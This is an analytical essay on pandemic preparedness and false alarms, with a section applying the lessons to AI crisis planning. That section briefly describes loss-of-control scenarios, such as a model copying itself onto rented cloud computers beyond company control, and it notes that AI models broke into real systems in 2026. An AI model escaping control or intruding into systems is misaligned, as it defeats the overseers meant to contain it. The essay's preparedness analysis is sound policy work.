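Finishing the work on Cygnus would only partly have helped Britain. More capacity in social care might have saved many lives in the spring of 2020. But the exercise's scenario began with the virus already widespread, so its 22 lessons were mostly about coping with the sick and the dead. Completing them all would still have left Britain unable to test and trace on a large scale.

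### A plan that assumed nobody could stop the virus

That gap came from the national plan, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 2011. It assumed that, without effective treatment, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of them would die, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Officials were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. The strategy held that nobody could contain a new virus abroad or when it reached Britain, so it concentrated on treatment and on keeping services running. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible.

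Hancock called this a "flawed doctrine" and told the inquiry that it was a bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He was probably right, because an influenza virus as deadly as the one in the plan would have killed several times as many people as COVID-19 did in Britain, and the plan offered little to slow it. Hallett accepts much of the criticism but counts Hancock among those responsible, because he had been in charge of the strategy for about eighteen months before he abandoned it.

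Influenza was a sensible first priority. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the inquiry that it was, and still is, the largest predictable threat of its kind, and officials believed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything". Their mistake was to plan for nothing else on that scale. After Ebola, England had set up a separate programme to trace and isolate patients with rare and deadly infections such as MERS, but it provided only eight specialist beds, and health officials regarded a few hundred cases as a large outbreak. COVID-19 required tracing and isolation on the scale of the influenza plan, and nobody had worked out how to do that.

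In 2005 Britain's Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation had controlled SARS without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. Planners had some reason to doubt that these measures would work again, because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill, while people with influenza often do. But they never examined the question. The government didn't revise its pandemic strategy in the eight years before COVID-19, even after MERS. Officials noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that it needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes.

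As a result, the government had to invent its response during the emergency. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that nobody had written guidelines for when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic either, and the government's response eventually cost an estimated £376 billion. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. That is a fair defence for the lack of a lockdown plan, but it doesn't excuse the lack of mass testing, which South Korea had prepared for after MERS.

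### A ranking with the United States first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. They gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and for related factors such as their health systems. The United States came first and Britain second. The average score was about 40, and the publishers warned that no country was fully prepared. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready.

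The table sets the scores of six countries against their confirmed COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | about 105 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | about 110 |
| Thailand | 6 | 73.2 | 0.1 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 2 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 0.5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | under 0.1 |

At first, researchers who compared many countries also found the Index a poor guide. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that a country's score did not correlate with how quickly it detected the virus or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), most published tests had similar results, and several found that countries with higher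 scores had more deaths.

Part of the trouble was that countries recorded different shares of their COVID-19 deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90% of the deaths, while a poorly prepared one loses 200 per 100,000 and records 30%. The official figures will be 90 and 60, so the better-prepared country will look worse. It probably also has more old people, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill.

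*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for missing deaths, age and income. A preparedness score ten points higher was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher 300 days after a country's first case, which could easily be chance. After adjustment for missing deaths and age, the same difference in score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, with a margin of error from no difference to 19.5% lower. At 100 days, the adjusted rate was about 16% lower.

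*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the link between index scores and deaths in the larger EU countries and Britain also changed over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). By the end of 2020 there was no link, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). One likely reason is that the virus reached well-connected rich countries first, and those countries were later quick to vaccinate. The comparison included so few countries that a handful of them could account for much of the change.

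The Index therefore seems to have measured something real but modest. It recorded the laboratories, plans and laws a country had, but couldn't predict whether its leaders would use them in time. A country could also rank high despite serious weaknesses. The United States came first overall but 175th for access to health care. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, note that much of the difference between countries remains unexplained.

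### Countries and scientists who started early

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. The government then built isolation rooms, connected public and private laboratories into one network, and changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, officials called test manufacturers to a meeting at a Seoul railway station and asked them to start work on a test. They approved the first one a week later. By the end of the year, about 900 of the country's 52 million people had died of COVID-19.

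Taiwan, which the Index left out, had suffered badly from SARS. In 2004 it set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, the day China told the WHO about the Wuhan outbreak, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan restricted travel early, traced and quarantined contacts, and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Both places had large outbreaks in 2022, after most people there had received a vaccine.

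Two successes don't prove that experience was the cause. New Zealand did about as well in 2020 without that experience, helped by its remoteness and early border closure. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, mostly around Toronto, and Ontario responded by stockpiling some 55 million respirators, but then let them expire. Hong Kong had also experienced SARS, and it kept COVID-19 under control for two years. But most of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived in 2022, and for a time it had the highest death rate in the world. A bad outbreak seems to have given governments a reason to prepare, but the results depended on what they built and whether they maintained it.

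The most valuable early work was done without a particular pandemic in mind. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to alter mRNA so that it didn't provoke a damaging reaction. By 2017 scientists working on MERS had found how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies recognise best.

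Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and American government researchers settled their vaccine's design two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. In December Britain approved a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The lead time for these vaccines was at least fifteen years, although people often describe them as made in eleven months. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

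### The same failures in AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to test a common reason for optimism, that a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. In a slow takeoff, AI would transform the world over years instead of suddenly. By one definition, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

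Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered all three advantages and that most governments wasted them. They had SARS to learn from, but didn't apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China and mostly failed to stock up on equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who wanted early action risked looking hysterical. Krakovna concluded that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

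The argument fits Britain and the United States well but South Korea and Taiwan poorly, since those two used an earlier outbreak to prepare for a different virus. Their example supports Krakovna's condition about institutions but makes it look easier to meet. A later commenter on the essay says that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and takes this as a sign that practice helps, at least with warnings that resemble earlier ones. Practice may be harder to get with AI because models improve every few months, so the next incident may not look much like the last.

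Lapsed funding is the failure AI policy has had the least time to repeat, because governments have only recently begun to spend money on AI emergencies, but the conditions for it are present. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments invest too little in crisis response because everyone shares the benefit, while the burden falls on whoever pays for standby capacity or slows down. Monitoring also needs staff and data every year. Without them, it declines into occasional check-ins that give no useful warning, much as a stockpile of respirators expires if no one replaces it.

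AI companies are in some ways at an earlier stage of emergency planning than Britain was in 2016. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies on what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, such as adding safeguards or holding back its release. Mengesha points out that these policies cover prevention within one company. They leave open how rival companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed, so those involved might first discuss this seriously during the emergency.

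The policies also treat each hazard separately. They have no clear procedure for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. British planners had similarly prepared for influenza and for rare infections, but COVID-19 fit neither category.

Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Britain had plenty of plans and a board to oversee them, which suggests that the plans in such a register might not lead to action. The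 strongest part of the proposal is therefore that companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met. Companies would probably resist this more than anything else in the scheme.

### Planning for functions instead of scenarios

Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official when COVID-19 struck, told the British inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI. They object to the usual method, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top. Experts disagree too widely about AI for such a ranking to mean much. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away,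 and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year.

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would have to do in a crisis. For example, nobody can give a reliable probability that an unreleased model will copy itself onto rented cloud computers, but officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the machines down. If they do this for many different crises, they can see which functions keep coming up.

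The first step is to collect scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind they varied three features, each with two settings. A cyberattack, for example, could be deliberate or accidental, could involve AI that few or many people have, and could proceed with or without a human approving each action. This gives eight combinations, which leads planners to include cases they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The library has 28 scenarios.

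Next they list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment or containing its computing power. Planners then judge every capability in every scenario using five questions, and write down their reasons before giving a score.

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
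| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do to others? | 1 to 3 |

Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. One cautious rule, "no regret", counts the scenarios where a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for harm to others. A capability that passes in 21 of the 28 scenarios gets 0.75. Another rule counts only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome, and a third considers only the worst scenarios. Officials can change the rule without redoing the ratings, but they should redo the ratings when agreed signs show that the world has changed.

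Mengesha and colleagues have tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each judgement, so the results are illustrative. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which getting institutions moving fell to 0.04 and containing a model's deployment scored highest, at 0.32. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

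The method may have produced some of these findings. Coordination is useful in nearly any emergency, partly because the word covers so much, so a rule that rewards breadth will always favour it. Mass testing would have looked like a specialised measure before 2020, yet it was what Britain lacked most. The decisive-measures rule guards against this problem, which is a good reason to use more than one rule. The claim that 12 capabilities are indispensable rests on the judgement of a few researchers about crises that no government has handled. Each person who rated the whole table would have to make 1,820 judgements before anyone compared answers.

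Several governments already prepare for other dangers by testing their defences against a wide range of possible futures instead of a single forecast. American defence planners adopted a version of this, called capability-based planning, in the early 2000s, and US bank regulators and Dutch flood engineers use similar methods. In 2026 Britain assessed all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities and had a separate team challenge the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no government had seriously applied the method to AI. Existing plans for AI emergencies, such as the research organisation RAND's plan for loss of control, each cover a single kind of crisis.

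The American record also shows that listing needed capabilities can do little alone. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published a list of target capabilities based on 15 planning scenarios. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the list, but one of the others was an influenza pandemic. Thirteen years before COVID-19, the United States thus had the right scenario and a list of what it would need, yet it still ran short of masks. A better list can correct a plan for the wrong event, but someone still has to pay for the capabilities on it and finish building them.

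Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments start by naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at the AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators they would need to call. Both steps cost little. In Britain, nobody yet has the job of working out which capabilities the government as a whole would need. The means to contain a runaway model would cost more, because a government would have to keep trained staff, legal powers and technical access ready for years without using them.

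## What false alarms do to later warnings

A government that keeps emergency powers and equipment ready will sooner or later use them against a danger that doesn't arrive. The public may then be slower to believe the next warning, and officials may be slower to give one.

### Why nothing happened

A false alarm is a warning that people spend money or effort acting on, after which the feared event doesn't happen or is mild. The term describes the outcome and leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. The warning may have exaggerated an unlikely event, or the event may have had a real one-in-ten chance of happening, which justified the warning even though the event didn't occur. If people prevented the event by acting on the warning, the alarm wasn't false. These cases are hard to tell apart in hindsight, because in each one people spent a lot and no disaster followed.

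The hardest example is Y2K. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing the faults, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The engineers who had done the work believed they had averted a disaster. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin replied that countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems.

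Comparing those who prepared for the Y2K bug with those who didn't is the right test, but it isn't decisive, because the late starters generally relied less on computers and got much of their software from companies that had already corrected it. Some faults that engineers missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The danger was probably real for banks, hospitals and power companies, but many other organisations could probably have waited and repaired whatever broke.

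False alarms can reduce trust, which changes when a warning is worth giving. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p. If false alarms did no harm, the precaution would be worth taking whenever p is above C/L. For a £1 million precaution against a £50 million loss, that means any chance above 2%. Suppose instead that each false alarm does damage K by making people slower to respond next time. The threshold rises to (C + K)/(L + K). If K is £4 million, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above about 9%. An agency that overestimates K will therefore fail to warn of dangers it should mention.

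### The 1976 vaccination campaign

After the swine flu campaign ended, US health secretary Joseph Califano asked political scientist Richard Neustadt and doctor Harvey Fineberg to find out how the government came to run it. They gave their account in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*. By March 1976, officials knew of one death, 13 sick soldiers and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix. They had searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries and found no further spread between people.

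On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody debated the odds at the meeting. They had to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers, who needed fertilised eggs to grow the vaccine, were about to slaughter the roosters. The advisers agreed to go ahead. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer.

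David Sencer, the CDC's director, then combined making the vaccine and giving it to people in one proposal with one deadline, because a vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune and air travellers could spread influenza across the country in that time. A senior colleague had also pointed out how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. President Ford accepted the proposal.

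Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The deaths were a coincidence. A CDC official explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die each day. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of their book, that officials should have prepared the states and the press for such deaths. Some at the CDC had expected them, but feared that mentioning them would put people off vaccination.

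In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. More cases followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. American doctors were already seeing about 5,000 cases a year, so some vaccinated people were bound to develop it by chance. But when the CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states, the early results suggested a higher risk among the vaccinated. Officials couldn't yet estimate that risk for the consent form, so they stopped the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. That autumn, investigators had found one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

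Epidemiologists later counted 532 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people and estimated that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 recipients. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths.

Sencer, whom Califano dismissed in February 1977, continued to defend the campaign. He and his former colleague Donald Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, and that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its risks if the virus had spread. This is a good defence of what they did in March, but it is weaker for October, when six more months, including a Southern Hemisphere winter, had passed without a second outbreak. Sencer and Millar also accept that the decision to start injecting people deserves serious debate.

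In a later chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made the vaccine at once and tied its use to a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That would have answered Alexander's question and given Ford a respectable way to stop, which he lacked because he had never told the public what would change his mind.

Neustadt and Fineberg also predicted that for some years people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They offered no measurement to support this, but a television science reporter had told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion. The episode also taught officials to separate the decision to order a vaccine from the decision to use it. In 2009 the US government ordered swine flu vaccine in May and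 waited until later in the summer to decide whether to use it.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases. By the following April, countries had reported about 18,000 confirmed deaths, but the true number was much higher. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, a news report from five years later, gives estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths. That is similar to the toll of a fairly mild ordinary flu season, but the dead were younger than usual, so they lost more years of life.

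In June 2010 European parliamentarians accused the WHO of vastly overestimating the danger of H1N1. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and warned that a loss of confidence in health agencies could be disastrous when a more severe disease arrived.

The report behind that resolution, British politician Flynn's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), gave several grounds for suspicion. In May 2009 the WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its online description of a pandemic. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO also refused to name the experts on its emergency committee, so outsiders couldn't check whether they had ties to the vaccine manufacturers.

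The WHO had meanwhile asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Fineberg, the co-author of the 1976 study, to review its conduct. The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence that companies had influenced any decision. It also found that the WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

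Fineberg's committee also insisted that critics judge the WHO by what it could have known at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals with the virus that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The pandemic's severity was still very uncertain well after governments had to order vaccine.

However, the committee upheld several complaints. It criticised the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, handling their conflicts of interest poorly, and cutting back its press briefings after the declaration. The WHO had also changed its online description without explanation, which made an attempt to be consistent look like a cover-up.

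The committee's defence is convincing for the early decisions, but it doesn't show that the WHO was right to keep its highest alert in place after the pandemic turned out to be mild. When Flynn asked about this, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's senior influenza adviser, replied that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. That justifies ordering the vaccine, but officials could have kept the orders and told the public that the danger looked smaller. The alert scale made this awkward because its levels measured only how far the virus had spread. The committee recommended assessing severity separately.

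### What officials did the next time

France has the best-known claim that the 2009 alarm weakened later preparation. Its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered almost 94 million doses of vaccine, according to the think tank Terra Nova in *Du H1N1 au Covid-19* (2020), for a country of about 65 million people. Fewer than one in ten took it. The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* reports that the affair destroyed Bachelot's political career and left politicians wary of overreacting. (She returned to government in July 2020, as culture minister.)

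Didier Houssin, who ran France's preparations as director general of health, told parliament under oath in June 2020 that the "violent" criticism of 2010 had played a major role in weakening those preparations. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Didier Houssin, ancien directeur général de la Santé* (2020), France still had 1.7 billion masks in April 2010. The Connexion reports that it had about 100 million by the eve of COVID-19.

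Houssin had an interest in blaming his critics, but he also named other causes. Experts doubted that masks worked, budgets were tight, and smaller health emergencies kept taking officials' attention. The American stockpile also ran down after 2009, although Americans had mostly complained that year of too little vaccine, so ordinary neglect can evidently deplete a stockpile without a false alarm. In France the row probably made it easier for officials to let the mask stockpile shrink, but nobody can say how many masks they would otherwise have kept.

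The WHO's response to Ebola offers stronger evidence than Houssin's recollections, because it includes internal memos written before anyone knew how the epidemic would turn out. The WHO declared an emergency only in August 2014, two or three months after the epidemic's size was clear. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, attributes the delay partly to the criticism over H1N1. An independent panel of 19 specialists saw the memos, which, according to the NZ Herald, showed that officials feared criticism if the outbreak proved mild, as in 2009. Officials also worried about offending African governments, and the WHO had cut its staff in Africa, so the fear of another false alarm was one cause among several.

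Houssin, who by 2020 chaired the WHO's emergency committee, told the French parliament that the WHO had convened it earlier for COVID-19 than for Ebola or H1N1. The committee was split at its first meeting and waited a week before supporting a declaration. He admitted that it may have lost a week as a result, but said the right point between haste and delay was hard to find.

### Whether the public stops listening

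Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In experiments published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat produced weaker physical signs of fear. Mackie (2023) cites Breznitz in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for people who issue warnings, and advises that one false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, though repeated false alarms do more damage.

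Fear measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to what people do, so later researchers studied decisions. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide, night after night, whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. The volunteers had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. The study had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but the effect was moderate. A small reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

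Tornado warnings are a tougher test because people's lives depend on them, and about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. The main studies disagree about whether these false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings.

| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter, 2009 | Casualties from US tornadoes | Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries |
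| Trainor and colleagues, 2015 | Survey of about 800 people | People took less protective action in counties with more false alarms |
| Lim and colleagues, 2019 | Surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US | A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action |

Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which matter more than what people tell a survey, but they couldn't tell whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Survey respondents, meanwhile, may misremember or flatter themselves. Both Trainor's and Lim's teams found that residents had little idea how often their local warnings were false, which makes it hard to explain how the false alarm rate could affect their behaviour. Perhaps people pick up a habit of staying put from their neighbours.

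Even the largest of these estimates doesn't make it safer to stay silent. Suppose a tornado would kill ten people without a warning and five with one. If false alarms raise the deaths with a warning by 29%, the warning still saves between three and four lives. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings will also miss more tornadoes, and people also trust forecasters less after a missed tornado.

These findings apply only loosely to pandemics and AI. Tornado warnings are routine, and nobody resigns over a false one. A minister who orders 94 million doses for a false alarm may be remembered only for that, so officials have more reason than the public to become cautious afterward. Climate deadlines that have passed and revised AI timelines are more like tornado warnings, because the public hears a new one every year or so.

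### GPT-2 and the pause letter

Critics of AI safety often cite two alarms as false. One came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November.

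In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, wrote that companies were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They wanted to use the pause to develop shared safety rules. They also asked governments to impose a pause if the companies refused, and no company agreed to one.

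Each alarm combined several claims, and they have fared differently.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People might do serious harm with GPT-2 | No wave of misuse followed its full release | Failed |
| People would misuse language models of this kind | Spammers, fraudsters and propagandists adopted later models | Right, but premature |
| Companies can't reliably control their most capable models | Several companies' models broke into real systems in 2026 | Right |
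| Going beyond GPT-4 was too dangerous without a pause | Companies went well beyond it without a catastrophe so far | Unproven, and probably premature |
| A six-month pause would make AI safer | Nobody paused | Never tested |

The GPT-2 warning is easier to judge than the Y2K warning because OpenAI removed its own precaution. If the staged release had been preventing a flood of fake news, the flood should have come after the full release in November 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no flood followed. The warning about that model was therefore wrong, but the types of misuse OpenAI listed did become common after ChatGPT appeared about three years later.

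The mistake also did little direct harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model that two recent graduates had imitated by August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Headline writers nonetheless described the model as "too dangerous to release", and critics still bring up that phrase when a company holds back a new model. OpenAI lost more credibility than time, much as the CDC did in 1976 on a far larger scale.

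The pause letter doesn't meet the definition of a false alarm, since nobody gave up anything to act on it. The fact that no catastrophe has happened is also only weak evidence against its warning. The signatories gave no date or odds, and even someone who saw a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026 would not have expected one. But a warning this vague can't earn much credit either, because almost nothing except proof that AI is safe would count against it.

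The decision to set the limit at GPT-4 looks worst in hindsight. Hundreds of millions of people now use stronger models, and Leicht's objection that a movement built around that limit would be left with a useless demand seems right. The signatories could have avoided this by naming a dangerous ability instead of a product, as Alexander wanted the vaccine advisers to name the evidence that would change their plans. Their more general request looks better now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company had kept training new models in 2023, asked the industry to slow down.

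## What governments do after a shock

Governments responded to COVID-19 with new rules, a new fund and a treaty, but six years later the treaty is not in force and money for preparedness is shrinking. People who doubt that governments will act on a forecast often expect them to act after a disaster, and COVID-19 was about as severe a test of that expectation as possible. It killed millions of people and disrupted nearly every country, so ministers could no longer treat a pandemic as a remote danger.

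### Pandemic policy since 2020

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The talks took 13 formal rounds (IISD, *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*). In May 2025, governments approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics*, 2025).

Governments reached the pandemic agreement partly by postponing the hardest question, which was what a country should receive for sharing a dangerous virus. Under the planned system, the country would quickly hand over samples and genetic data, and would get a share of any vaccines, tests and medicines that companies made from them. Developing countries want binding contracts with the manufacturers, so that they don't give away a virus and then get the vaccine last. Negotiators still have to settle the details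 in an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until they finish it.

Governments were supposed to finish negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026. That month, WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, possibly another year. After a round of talks in September, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, governments confirmed that they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark, who chair an independent panel on pandemics, propose a two-year target for ratification in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025). If governments meet both targets, the agreement will take effect in 2029,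 more than nine years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

Some of this delay may be worthwhile, because countries that think a treaty is unfair may ignore it during an outbreak. But Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the original talks, warns that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who began them. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) also quotes a former Ethiopian health minister, who said some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have only one or two. A delegation with only one expert has to start again if that person leaves.

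Governments moved faster when they changed rules they already had. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Changes to these regulations bind every member state that doesn't reject them in time, so the amendments didn't need 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States rejected them, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

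Governments have found funding harder to sustain than rules. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of a spending plan, but Congress dropped the money before passing a smaller version of the plan as the Inflation Reduction Act. In 2022 donors set up the Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. By September 2025 it had received $2.25 billion, or roughly $750 million a year. Governments had acknowledged in 2023 that these countries needed an extra $10 billion a year from abroad. The fund, which is not their only source of help, was covering about 7.5% of that need.

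Other funding was shrinking at the same time. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark report that the WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 by 21%, partly because of the American withdrawal. They also cite a projection that traditional donors would cut development aid by up to 17% in 2025. In *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, Sassmannshausen (November 2026) reported that countries were likely to replace lost health grants with loans from development banks, often on unpublished terms. Loans are a poor fit for preparedness because a laboratory that catches an outbreak early protects the whole world, but only the country that borrowed for it repays the bank.

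The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which had warned of "panic and neglect" just before COVID-19, reviewed the decade in May 2026. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), it reported that development aid was falling to levels last seen in 2009 and that investment had not kept pace with the growing risk. It also found that vaccines for mpox, a disease related to smallpox, reached affected poor countries almost two years after the outbreak began, longer than the 17 months COVID-19 vaccines had taken.

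That comparison understates how slow the mpox response was. Scientists needed about a year to develop and test the first COVID-19 vaccines, and poor countries waited about five more months to get them. An mpox vaccine already existed when the outbreak began, so nearly all of the two years went to approving, buying and delivering it. Mpox was much less deadly, which may explain some of the difference, but the world had supposedly just learned from COVID-19 how to get vaccines to poor countries.

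The bodies meant to notice neglect of pandemic preparedness are among the first to close. The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat is due to close by early 2027.

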